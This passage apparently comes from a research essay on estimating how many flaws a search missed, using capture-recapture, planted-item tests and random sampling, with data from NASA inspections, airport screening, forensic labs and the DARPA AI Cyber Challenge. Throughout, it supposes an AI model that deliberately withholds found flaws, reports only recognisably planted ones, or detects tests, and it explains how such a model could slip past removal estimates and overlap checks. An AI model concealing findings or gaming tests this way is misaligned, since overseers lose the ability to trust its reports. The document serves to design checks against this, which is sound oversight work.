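For the program with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, this gives 68 with two searchers and 78 with four, still well short of 100.

In the simulations, Mt generally underestimated the total but did better than the jackknife, which could overestimate it severely. Sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty improved the Mt estimates, but each group has to be large enough for some of its flaws to appear on more than one list.

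### Real reviewers and known flaws

Briand and colleagues tested these estimators, and four others, on real reviews. The data came from two experiments in 1994 and 1995 at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals read requirements documents of 16 to 27 pages. There were eight documents, counting revised versions separately, each with 15 to 29 known flaws and six to eight readers. The flaws were natural: some were made when the documents were written, and others had been found later in development and put back by the experimenters. Briand and colleagues then worked out what every possible team of two to six readers would have reported, and how many flaws each estimator would have predicted from the team's lists.

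Most estimates were too low. With two reviewers, the median estimate was below the true number by 45 percent for Mt and 52 percent for the jackknife. With two lists, the jackknife formula adds at most half the number of flaws already found, so it could hardly have done well. With three reviewers, the shortfalls were 34 percent for Mt and 28 percent for the jackknife. With four or more, the estimators that allow for differences in difficulty between flaws had median errors of 5 to 16 percent.

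Briand and colleagues therefore advised against using capture-recapture with fewer than four reviewers unless it has been shown to work in that setting, and recommended the jackknife for four or five. This reverses Vander Wiel and Votta's ranking. Briand and colleagues did not find that the jackknife severely overestimated, and suggest that the small number of flaws and the use of real data may explain the difference. The real reviews are the better guide to how people search, although all eight documents came from one organisation. Allowing for differences in skill between reviewers added little, perhaps because the NASA reviewers were all experienced. A team that mixes strong and weak AI models might need a method that allows for differences both in reviewers' skill and in how hard each flaw is to find.

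Estimators based on Chao's work had some of the smallest median errors, but they occasionally failed badly. One estimate for a team of three was fifteen times the true number. Chao's formula for Mh divides by the number of flaws on exactly two lists, which can be very small in a short document. When that number is zero, the formula gives no estimate, which happened in 20 percent of the trials with four reviewers and fewer than 12 flaws.

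### How much the estimates recover

Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* lists the counts from the same NASA experiments, including runs that Briand and colleagues left out. In one of those runs, six reviewers read a cash machine specification that contained 30 flaws by Padberg's count. Individually they found 9, 7, 6, 13, 9 and 6 flaws, and together they found 23 different ones.

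These counts are enough for an Mt estimate. If the document contains N flaws, the first reviewer misses any given flaw with probability 1 − 9/N, the second with probability 1 − 7/N, and so on. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all six reviewers miss a given flaw. The estimate is the value of N at which N times that chance equals N − 23, the number of flaws no reviewer found, and it comes to about 25. This is only 17 percent below the true total, but it implies that two flaws remained when there were seven.

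The better estimators recover more than this. By Padberg's counts, the full teams overlooked a median of 30 percent of the flaws in the eight runs that Briand and colleagues used. An estimate that is 5 to 16 percent too low therefore accounts for very roughly half to four fifths of what a typical team missed. This is better than assuming the list is complete, but it still undercounts the missing flaws.

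The median also does not show how widely teams differed. In 1994 six professionals found only 6 of the 18 flaws in one NASA specification. A year later, seven others found all 15 flaws in a slightly revised version.

How thoroughly the reviewers search can affect whether the estimate is too high or too low. In Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam's *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, readers looked for 38 planted spelling and grammar errors in a text, and the Mt estimate was too low. When the errors were split into those that more than 40 percent of readers had found and the rest, and each group was estimated separately, the total rose but was still too low. Putting the errors that only one reader had found in their own group made the total too high. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method*,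 used C programs with 16 to 35 flaws, and Mt consistently overestimated the number. The reviewers had found nearly all the flaws, and no estimate can be lower than the number already found, so the estimates had little room to be too low.

For this reason, engineers cannot fix the estimates just by multiplying them by a correction factor. Suppose past estimates were typically 30 percent too low, so engineers divide each new one by 0.7. If two documents have 20 flaws each and the raw estimates are 10 and 18, the corrected estimates are about 14, which is still too low, and 26, which is now too high. Briand and colleagues found this pattern when they corrected the estimates for each document using the errors on the others. With two reviewers, the correction also made the jackknife's variance 3.7 times as large. Runeson and Wohlin had more success with a correction that used past experience to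 decide how to group the flaws. It gave significantly better results than Mt without grouping.

Padberg relies on past inspections even more heavily. The method looks for totals that would make the new inspection resemble earlier ones, both in the share of flaws found and in how much the reviewers differed. When Padberg left out each NASA run in turn and estimated its total from the others, the average error was 6.6 percent on the cash-machine and parking-garage documents. On the other half of the runs, the method gave its estimates such low confidence that Padberg discarded them. That warning is useful, and Padberg notes that capture-recapture doesn't provide one. But a record of past inspections helps only if the searcher behaves as it did before, so it would not help with an AI model that has started to withhold findings.

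### Deciding whether to search again

An inaccurate estimate of the number of flaws may still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated two-person code inspections under 48 combinations of reviewer skill, flaw difficulty and the share of difficult flaws. They measured how often each estimator led to the right choice between passing the code and inspecting it again. Chapman's version of the Lincoln-Petersen formula did best, and it also beat the usual practice of never inspecting again.

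Suppose the engineers want a second search whenever the first has found less than 70 percent of the flaws. If the reviewers find 20 of 50 flaws and the estimated total is 35, they appear to have found 57 percent instead of 40, and the engineers correctly order another search. But if the reviewers find 28 and the estimate is again 35, they appear to have found 80 percent when they really found 56, and the engineers wrongly pass the code. Underestimates always make a second search less likely, so they do the most harm when the first search is mediocre but not terrible.

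Briand and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers guessed how much they had found, and the median error was zero. Asking reviewers takes less work than applying a formula, but an overseer who suspects an AI model of holding back findings can hardly rely on the model's own guess.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator with Mh. There was still little experience of using it, and the paper called for reports from real projects. *Estimating the number of components with defects* (Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues), a case study, judged that capture-recapture and two rival approaches worked "quite well" in practice, but it counted faulty components instead of individual flaws. That is an easier task, since two testers who find different flaws in the same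 component still agree that it is faulty.

### Searching for documents

People who compile systematic reviews, which summarise all the research on a medical question, also need to know what their searches missed. Airey, Spoor and colleagues, in *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, describe an attempt to check a register of diabetes trials for the Cochrane Collaboration, which produces such reviews. They compared a search of Medline, a database of medical articles, with a hand search, in which people look through the journals directly. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature* made the same comparison for a single journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, from January 1984 to October 1994.

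A hand search of one journal can produce a nearly complete list of its trials. If the searchers find every trial, Medline's recall is the share of those trials that also appears in the Medline results, and this calculation doesn't assume independence. If they miss some, the Lincoln-Petersen formula can correct for it, provided that the trials they miss are not the same ones that Medline's search terms fail to match. Both searches could easily miss a trial whose report never mentions that patients were assigned at random.

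Comparing databases takes less work but is less reliable. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching* tested an estimate based on four databases for deciding when to stop looking for articles on osteoporosis. Large medical databases index many of the same journals, and reviewers often use similar search terms in each, so an article missing from one is more likely to be missing from the others. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

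A review of quality indicators in trauma care had collected 40 articles, and capture-recapture suggested that it had missed three, with a 95 percent interval from zero to six. Such a narrow interval can be falsely reassuring, because it covers only chance variation. If the searches all missed the same articles, such as those in languages that none of the search terms covered, those articles would not affect the overlap, and the interval would be just as narrow.

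### Fuzzing as a survey of species

Fuzzers can repeat a search millions of times, so they produce far more data than six reviewers do. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating a fuzzing campaign as a survey of species. Each generated input is a draw, and each bug it could trigger is a species. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will trigger a new bug. If a million inputs have triggered five different bugs once each, that chance is about five in a million, and engineers can use it to decide whether continuing is worthwhile.

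Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the meaning of this number depends on who is sampling. A bug is common for a fuzzer if the fuzzer's inputs often hit it, but we can't infer from this how often users will. The difference is even greater for security flaws, because an attacker may work out the one input that triggers a flaw even if random inputs would almost never hit it.

Some bugs also hide others, because the code behind a crash cannot run until somebody fixes the crash. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that this does not undermine an estimate of the risk to users. Anyone who could reach the hidden bug would meet the one in front of it first, so the hidden bug cannot add to the number of users affected. This applies only to the current program. After a fix, users may reach bugs that were hidden, so the engineers need new reports.

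Many modern fuzzers also violate the assumption that the chance of triggering a given bug stays constant. They keep inputs that reached new code and vary them further, so the chance rises during the campaign. In 2021 Böhme and two colleagues reported that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers, and that engineers who trusted them could stop far too early. An AI model that follows up its own leads searches more like these fuzzers than like a random one.

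Geer also discusses removal, another way biologists use repeated searches. If a first hunt takes 78 frogs from a pond and an equally long second hunt takes 57 of those left, the decline suggests that the pond originally held about 290. With n1 finds in the first search and n2 in the second, the estimate is n1² ÷ (n1 − n2). Geer hoped that methods like this could show whether software vulnerabilities are sparse enough that each fix makes a program noticeably safer, or so dense that one fix hardly matters.

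Removal needs only one searcher, which makes it attractive for use with AI models, but that searcher can easily distort the estimate. A model that found 60 percent of the flaws in each search and reported them all would report 30 of the company's 50. After the engineers fixed those, it would report 12 of the remaining 20, and the formula would give 900/18, or 50. A model that withheld flaws to make the code look clean could report 30 and then only three. The estimate would be about 33, the number already reported, and the engineers would conclude that no flaws were left.

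### Disputes over hidden populations

Governments and aid organisations use capture-recapture to count people who are hard to find, such as drug users or war victims, and the true number in these cases usually remains unknown. The lists come from police, hospitals, charities and other bodies, which often refer people to one another. Analysts therefore have to model the dependence between the lists, and their choices can change the estimate a great deal.

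Two analyses of the same lists of victims gave different death tolls for Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. In 2003 the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission matched lists containing about 25,000 victims and estimated that about 69,000 people had died, with a 95 percent interval from 61,000 to 78,000. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the lists and put the total at about 48,000. The commission attributed the largest share of the deaths to the Shining Path guerrillas, while Rendon attributed more to the state.

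Statisticians who had worked on the commission's estimate rejected the reanalysis. In a separate study, they added a large list the government published in 2006, used a model that allows for heterogeneity, and arrived at about 58,000. This is well above Rendon's figure but below the lower end of the commission's original interval. That interval accounted for uncertainty within the chosen model but not for uncertainty about which model to choose.

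Defenders of the method can reply that the alternative to an uncertain estimate is often a raw count, which is worse. All three analyses imply that the lists contained about half of the victims or fewer, so treating the lists as complete would have been a larger error than choosing the wrong model. Critics can answer that this supports only the claim that many victims are missing. Zhang and colleagues' simulated disease data fitted widely different totals, so the lists may reveal little about how many are missing. For engineers judging an AI model's list, the method is easier to defend as a way to decide whether to keep searching than as a way to estimate how many flaws the model left out.

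### Searching a random sample

A more direct check avoids most of these assumptions. The engineers choose parts of the material at random, have experts search them exhaustively, and count the flaws the model did not report.

Suppose the company's code has 2,000 files, and the 20 flaws missing from the model's list are in 20 different files. The engineers draw 300 files, and the experts find three unreported flaws in them. Multiplying three by 2,000/300 gives an estimate of 20 missing flaws in the whole program. This works even if several models missed the same flaws, because every file had the same chance of being drawn.

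The drawback is the amount of work needed when flaws are rare. The table compares different samples when 20 of 2,000 files contain a missing flaw. The last column gives the largest number of missing flaws compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with finding none in the sample.

| Files searched | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Standard error of the estimate | Missing flaws possible if none found |
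|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 19 | up to 57 |
| 300 | 4% | 11 | up to 18 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 4.5 | up to 4 |

Searching 100 files takes a lot of expert time, and more than a third of such searches would find no missed flaws. If a random sample of n places contains no missed flaw, then at most about 3/n of all places contain one, at 95 percent confidence. To show that fewer than one file in a thousand has a missed flaw, the engineers would therefore need a clean sample of about 3,000 files, more than this program contains. To reduce the standard error of the estimate to five flaws, experts would have to search almost 900 files, or 44 percent of the code.

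The engineers can save effort by sampling some parts more heavily. They might search half of the files that handle passwords and a twentieth of the rest, then count each missed flaw they find as two in the password files and as 20 elsewhere. The estimate is still right on average. It becomes more precise if the missed flaws are concentrated in the password files, and less precise if they are not.

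Random sampling also works when a model withholds findings, as long as the engineers draw the sample after the model submits its list. The model then cannot take special care over the files experts will search. A flaw it found and concealed is as likely to be in the sample as one it overlooked. This is true even if several models conceal the same flaws, which the overlap between their lists would not reveal.

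The sample gives the engineers specific cases to investigate, though it doesn't show why a flaw is missing from the model's report. They can give the model one of the sampled files again with a generous budget and tell it to examine the file closely. If the model still doesn't report the flaw, it may be unable to find it or may be concealing it. If it reports the flaw at once, inability probably doesn't explain the first omission, though there could still be an innocent cause, such as a small budget or instructions that encouraged the model to stop early.

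All of this assumes that the experts find every flaw in the files they search, but the inspection trials suggest that they won't. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57 percent of the flaws in code and design documents. If the experts find 57 percent of the flaws missing from the model's list, the engineers will estimate about 11 missing flaws instead of 20. The experts will probably find a smaller share than that, because the model has already reported many of the easy flaws. They can spend far longer on each sampled file than they would in a routine inspection, but extra time won't help them find flaws they wouldn't recognise, so a model that conceals only such flaws will also pass this check.

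The flaws the experts find and confirm still give a lower limit on the number of missing flaws in the sampled files. To judge how far the true number might exceed that limit, the engineers need to know the experts' own recall. They could measure it by planting flaws in the sampled files, if the experts find planted flaws about as often as natural ones and do not search differently because they expect a test.

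## People who search while being tested with planted items

Airports, crime laboratories and medical journals have all planted items in the work of people who search for a living. Engineers who plant flaws need to know whether searchers recognise the planted items and whether planting changes how they search, and these results are relevant to both questions.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

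Airport screeners examine X-ray images of luggage for guns, knives and bombs, but they rarely see a real one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which shows screeners artificial threats, much as SAGE showed radar operators artificial aircraft. The system takes a pre-recorded X-ray image of a threat, chooses a position and angle for it, and merges it with the image of a passenger's bag. The threat looks realistic only if its colour and brightness fit the material and density of whatever it overlaps. A screener who flags the bag learns immediately that the threat was fictional.

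Airports record the share of planted threats that each screener catches. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88 percent of the fictional threats. They interviewed nine screeners. Five had noticed threats in odd positions or at odd angles, and four mentioned scenarios that no terrorist would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Then 51 other screeners rated 600 stored images. They judged the threat badly placed or aligned in 24 percent of the images and the scenario implausible in 26 percent. Overall, 34 percent had at least one of these faults. The share was 8 percent for threats in bags and 65 percent for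 threats among loose items in a tray.

The raters knew that every image contained a fictional threat and could press a button to see it outlined, so these percentages do not measure how often screeners at work recognise that a threat is fictional. The raters may also have overlooked some faults, since people who rarely see a real bomb may not know how it should look. But the ratings allow a rough check on the scores. Even if screeners caught every threat in the unrealistic third of the images, an overall rate of 88 percent would imply that they caught about 82 percent of the others.

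Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the scores to overstate how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, because those who catch more fictional threats also do better on a certification test. Mutation scores have the same strength and weakness. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that performance data in the United States are classified, so outsiders can check little of this there.

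Screeners who recognise a fictional threat have good reason to report it. But they may learn to look for badly merged images instead of weapons. They would then score well and miss real threats without meaning to hide anything.

### Why people miss rare targets

Planting also makes targets more common, which changes how people search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. The share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

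Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 percent. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session that they knew was an experiment, and missed 12 percent on average. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers, and the other eight were each found by at least one.

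The radiologists were therefore able to see most of the cancers they had missed at work. But cancer was rarer in their ordinary clinical work than in the laboratory, and they had also been told that the laboratory session was a test, so the study cannot show how much each difference mattered.

Laboratory experiments can change how rare targets are while keeping everything else the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the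 average may be too high. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

Greater reluctance to report does not seem to explain all of the hospital result. It should reduce false alarms and increase misses, and the radiologists' false alarms did fall, from 27 percent in the laboratory to 20 percent in the clinic. But under the standard model of such decisions, a fall of that size would raise misses from 12 percent to only about 17 percent, and they rose to 30 percent. This calculation is rough because the difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but it suggests that the radiologists also searched less effectively in the clinic.

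A test with too many planted items can make searchers look better than they are. Suppose a hospital tests its radiologists on a set of cases, half of which have cancer, and they find 88 percent of the cancers. In ordinary screening, the same radiologists then report 70 cancers. The hospital would estimate a total of 70/0.88, or about 80, and conclude that they missed ten. But if they find only 70 percent of cancers in ordinary screening, the total is 100 and they missed 30.

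Mixing planted items into ordinary work avoids part of this problem, because the searcher looks for planted and natural items under the same overall target rate. But planting may itself improve the search, so the score might not apply once the planting stops. The improvement may also be limited to the kinds of item planted. Becker and colleagues had people look for a rare T or a rare O among similar-looking letters, and added 50 trials with a known target to 150 ordinary ones. When all the added targets were the same letter, people became better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the other.

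In another version, one letter made up 80 percent of the added targets. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling that letter. So if engineers plant only one kind of flaw, recall could rise for that kind and stay the same for the rest. The estimated total would then be too low, and the results would resemble selective withholding even though the searcher had withheld nothing.

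Telling people about the planted items can also make them search for longer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added images with known targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 percent, and told participants why the images were added. In an experiment with letters as targets, participants took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without the added images. They probably found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no clear evidence that the planted images helped people tell targets from other items better than the existing practice of having two people read each image.

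### Disguised cases in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories regularly test their analysts, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began adding disguised test cases to its normal work in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect for each test case, obtain a case number from the police records system, package the evidence as the police would, and submit it under the name of an officer who has agreed to this.

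By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 cases and analysts had completed 901. They recognised 51 as tests. Another 40 completed cases were second opinions on firearms evidence, which the examiners knew were part of the programme. Excluding those 40, analysts recognised 5.9 percent of the completed cases as tests.

| Section | Completed | Recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
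| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Biology and multimedia | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The clues that an item was planted were often in the paperwork rather than the evidence. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. One examiner correctly suspected that a gun was planted because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

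To encourage analysts to speak up, the laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who identified a test and explained how they had recognised it, and charged one dollar for a wrong guess. Silence is therefore better evidence that an analyst did not recognise a test than it was in the hospital study, which offered no such reward. Judging how well analysts can tell tests from real cases also requires knowing how many real cases they mistook for tests. But if they recognised only 6 percent of the tests, they could hardly have withheld effort on real cases alone.

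Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, so the programme cannot show whether they did better on the tests they recognised. The standard was also lenient in places. For example, an analyst who developed no fingerprints on an object still got a satisfactory result if they had used the right techniques in the right order.

Later results from the firearms section show how much the scoring can matter. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 disguised cases in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. In 558 judgments where the laboratory knew the right answer, examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of those judgments (40 percent), including 31 percent of those on true matches and 74 percent of those on true non-matches.

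The laboratory accepts these answers because it chose some of the evidence to be difficult, and a cautious answer is often the right one. However, an examiner who avoided hard decisions could also pass. Engineers face the same choice when a model describes a planted flaw as a possible problem it could not confirm, and they need to decide before the test whether that counts as a find.

Some direct evidence suggests that analysts do better when they know they are being tested. In 1977 LaMotte and colleagues compared laboratories' results on declared test samples with their results on samples disguised as routine work. According to Hundl and colleagues, both false positives and false negatives were more frequent on the disguised samples. Greater reluctance to report cannot explain this result, because it would have increased false negatives but reduced false positives. The laboratories may have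 worked more carefully on the declared samples, or the disguised samples may have passed through more of the ordinary procedures, giving staff more opportunities to make mistakes.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have tested whether peer reviewers notice errors planted in a paper. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors, and none commented on more than five.

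The low average is more informative than the maximum of five. If every reviewer had a 25 percent chance of noticing each error, only about one in 240 would find six or more, so it would not be surprising if none of the 221 reviewers did. The maximum therefore does not show that three of the errors were too hard to find.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three accepted papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review, reports that reviewers spotted an average of about three of the nine major errors.

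Neither trial can show how much of this was due to lack of effort. A reviewer who overlooked a statistical error may not have understood the statistics, or may have read that page in a hurry. Reviewers also write an assessment for an editor, not a complete list of errors, so someone who has found two fatal errors may see no reason to mention a third. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to know what the same reviewers could find when trying their hardest and told to report everything.

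A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. The improvement could be small because the reviewers already knew what to look for but did not spend enough time, or because a short course cannot teach them what they lack, and the finding does not show which explanation is right.

Knowing about a study may affect reviewers less than it affects forensic analysts. In a separate trial of whether concealing or revealing identities improves reviews, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found no apparent Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know they are being studied. This is possibly because reviewers always expect an editor to read their work, so a study adds little scrutiny.

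### Applying this to AI models

Much of the practical advice from Houston also applies to models. A model can detect a suspicious file date, an unusual commit message or a run of similar edits, just as analysts noticed neat handwriting and consecutive case numbers. Engineers therefore have to disguise both a planted flaw and everything that comes with it.

The gift cards are harder to copy with an AI model. They worked because the analysts had nothing to gain from hiding that they had recognised a test, whereas a model that deliberately withholds findings would benefit from hiding it. The people in these studies also had no evident reason to conceal a real bomb, tumour or error. The studies can therefore show how often people recognise planted items and how planting affects their search, but not what a searcher with a reason to conceal natural items would do.

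It is also unclear whether models miss more flaws when flaws are rare. People form an expectation from the cases they have just seen. A model that starts a new session for each file has no recent cases to learn from, though its training or instructions may lead it to expect few flaws. A model that reads many files in one session could form expectations more as a person does. In Pushkar and colleagues' experiment, adding more flaws to a file usually lowered the models' recall, so results from people do not predict even the direction of the effect.

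Engineers can test this by planting flaws at several rates. They can also keep the rate low more easily than a hospital can. Planting 100 flaws at one per hundred files takes 10,000 files. Searching that many would be a lot of work for a person but may be practical for a model.

People also get tired and respond to incentives. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. If someone finds more after a change in pay, something besides ability limited the earlier result. Engineers can test a model in a similar way by varying its budget or instructions and checking whether it finds more.

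The main advantage of testing a model is that engineers can run it many times on the same material without it remembering earlier runs, which helps separate occasional misses from consistent ones. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but consistently miss a larger share of hard-to-see targets. If a model has a 70 percent chance of reporting a flaw in each independent run, at least one of three runs will report it 97 percent of the time. Repeated runs can therefore recover flaws that a model overlooks or withholds at random, but not those it always misses or conceals.

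Repeated runs also let engineers separate the effect of how common flaws are from the effect of being told that some are planted, which Evans and colleagues could not do. Engineers can give a model the same files with the same planted flaws in every run, and tell it about the planting in only half of the runs. Flaws are then equally common in both halves, so a consistent difference in recall must come from the announcement. If recall does not differ, the announcement may have no effect, or the model may have recognised the test without being told.

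## How often AI systems find the same flaws

Engineers can cheaply get a second list of flaws by running another AI system on the same code. The overlap between the two lists is a good guide to how many flaws both missed only if the systems tend to miss different ones. A contest in August 2025 offers a rare chance to check whether AI systems do, because seven of them searched the same programs for a known number of planted flaws.

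### The AI Cyber Challenge final

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, describes the final. Seven of the 42 semifinal teams competed in it, each with a system that combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models.

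The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old bugs but making them new so that they could not have appeared in any model's training data. A few were natural flaws that the organisers already knew about. Tasks covering a whole program contained 33 of the flaws, and tasks covering only a set of recent changes contained the other 30. To score for a find, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail, which kept most false reports out of the totals.

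Some of the planted flaws were easy to recognise as artificial. At least three were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions. A system that was withholding natural flaws could have safely reported these.

The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some reports of the contest give the total as 70, as DARPA's announcement originally did. DARPA corrected the total after the contest's administrator reviewed the count, but did not explain where the other seven had come from. The number found stayed at 54, so the correction raised the systems' combined recall from 77 to 86 percent.

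### The seeding estimate

The seeding formula can treat the seven systems as a single searcher. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and, by DARPA's count, 18 natural ones. The estimated number of natural flaws is therefore 18 × 63/54, or 21, which means the systems missed about three. The 95 percent interval, calculated as in the earlier examples, runs from 18 to 27. With the uncorrected total of 70 planted flaws, the estimate would have been 23.

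Later counts of the flaws the systems had found already exceeded 21. Zhang, Park and colleagues list 25 natural flaws in ten projects. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers who checked the finds after the contest reproduced 27. The formula gives about 29 with the first count and 31 or 32 with the second. The disagreement over how many natural flaws the systems had found was thus larger than the number they had supposedly missed.

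Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect any type of exception when processing a document. They therefore don't treat such a crash as a security problem, although the contest's systems found four natural flaws there. According to Woeste, some other projects had fixed the problems before anyone reported them, and OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, had already found one.

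Searches since the contest suggest that the systems missed far more than three natural flaws. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to one of the finalists' systems. The new system found three new flaws in pdfbox and one in mongoose, both of which were in the final. The mongoose developers have fixed their flaw, but the pdfbox developers had not confirmed theirs when the paper appeared. The finalists found three natural flaws in curl, which had 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by Stenberg's November count. These comparisons are loose because later versions of the code contain new flaws, and many of the curl vulnerabilities would not have caused the kind of crash the contest required.

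There are also good reasons to expect the formula to give too low a number here. The 30 flaws planted in recent changes were among 163 to 1,407 altered lines, and the systems could identify those lines. A natural flaw could be anywhere in a program of up to 4.9 million lines. All five curl tasks used flaws planted in recent changes, so the systems had little reason to search the rest of curl's code.

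The natural and planted flaws also differed in type. Of the 15 natural flaws that the systems found in Java projects, 14 made the program run out of memory or stack space. The planted Java flaws included many that let an attacker read files or run commands. Recall measured on one group may not hold for the other.

### The estimate from seven lists

Evaluators know how many flaws they planted, so they can compare that total with an estimate based on the overlap between systems' lists. The length of each system's list is its number of valid submissions.

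| System | Planted flaws found | Share of 63 | Known failure during the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 68% | Did not work on any POI task |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 65% | Fault in submitting repairs |
| Theori | 34 | 54% | No activity after the fourth of seven phases |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 44% | No activity after the third phase |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 44% | – |
| Shellphish | 28 | 44% | Configuration error |
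| Lacrosse | 1 | 2% | Crashed after running out of resources |

These lengths and the 54 different flaws found are enough for an estimate under the model Mt, which treats all flaws as equally easy to find. The calculation used for the six NASA reviewers gives about 54.1 here, which implies that the systems had found every flaw, but they had missed nine.

The same model shows how far the systems departed from its assumptions of independent searches and equally difficult flaws. Under those assumptions, seven systems with lists of these lengths would together have missed an average of about 0.5 of the 63 flaws. If a few submissions in the table were for natural flaws, the lists would be slightly shorter, but the estimate would still be below 55.

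The list lengths limit what a two-list estimate could have been, though they do not show how many flaws each pair of systems shared. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug found 43 and 41 flaws. Together they found at most 54 different flaws, so they shared at least 30. The Lincoln-Petersen formula then gives a total of at most 43 × 41/30, or about 59. An estimate that compares the summed overlaps of all 21 pairs of systems with the products of their list lengths is at most 60. An engineer working from these overlaps would have concluded too early that the search was nearly complete.

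The systems tended to find the same flaws partly because the flaws varied greatly in difficulty. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same tasks, and it triggered 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. The systems also had much in common. All seven ran fuzzers through the same entry points supplied by the organisers and paid for models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

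Several of the nine missed flaws had a common cause. Four were in pdfbox, where a single test program gave access to six planted flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a system triggered an easy one, the same hang kept recurring and prevented it from reaching the others. No system tried to repair the first flaw to get past it. Two more were in curl and required encryption or similar calculations, which language models tended to get wrong. Sheng and colleagues' later system found at least two flaws that no finalist had found, including one behind an encrypted message, so these flaws could be found. But the system used newer models, and its developers could study the contest's flaws while they built it.

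The fuzzer provides a better second list than another contestant does. It found 34 planted flaws, 32 of which the seven systems also found. The systems found 54 in total, so comparing their combined list with the fuzzer's gives an estimate of 54 × 34/32, or about 57. This is still too low, but it recovers about three of the nine flaws the systems missed, whereas the estimate from the systems' own lists recovered none.

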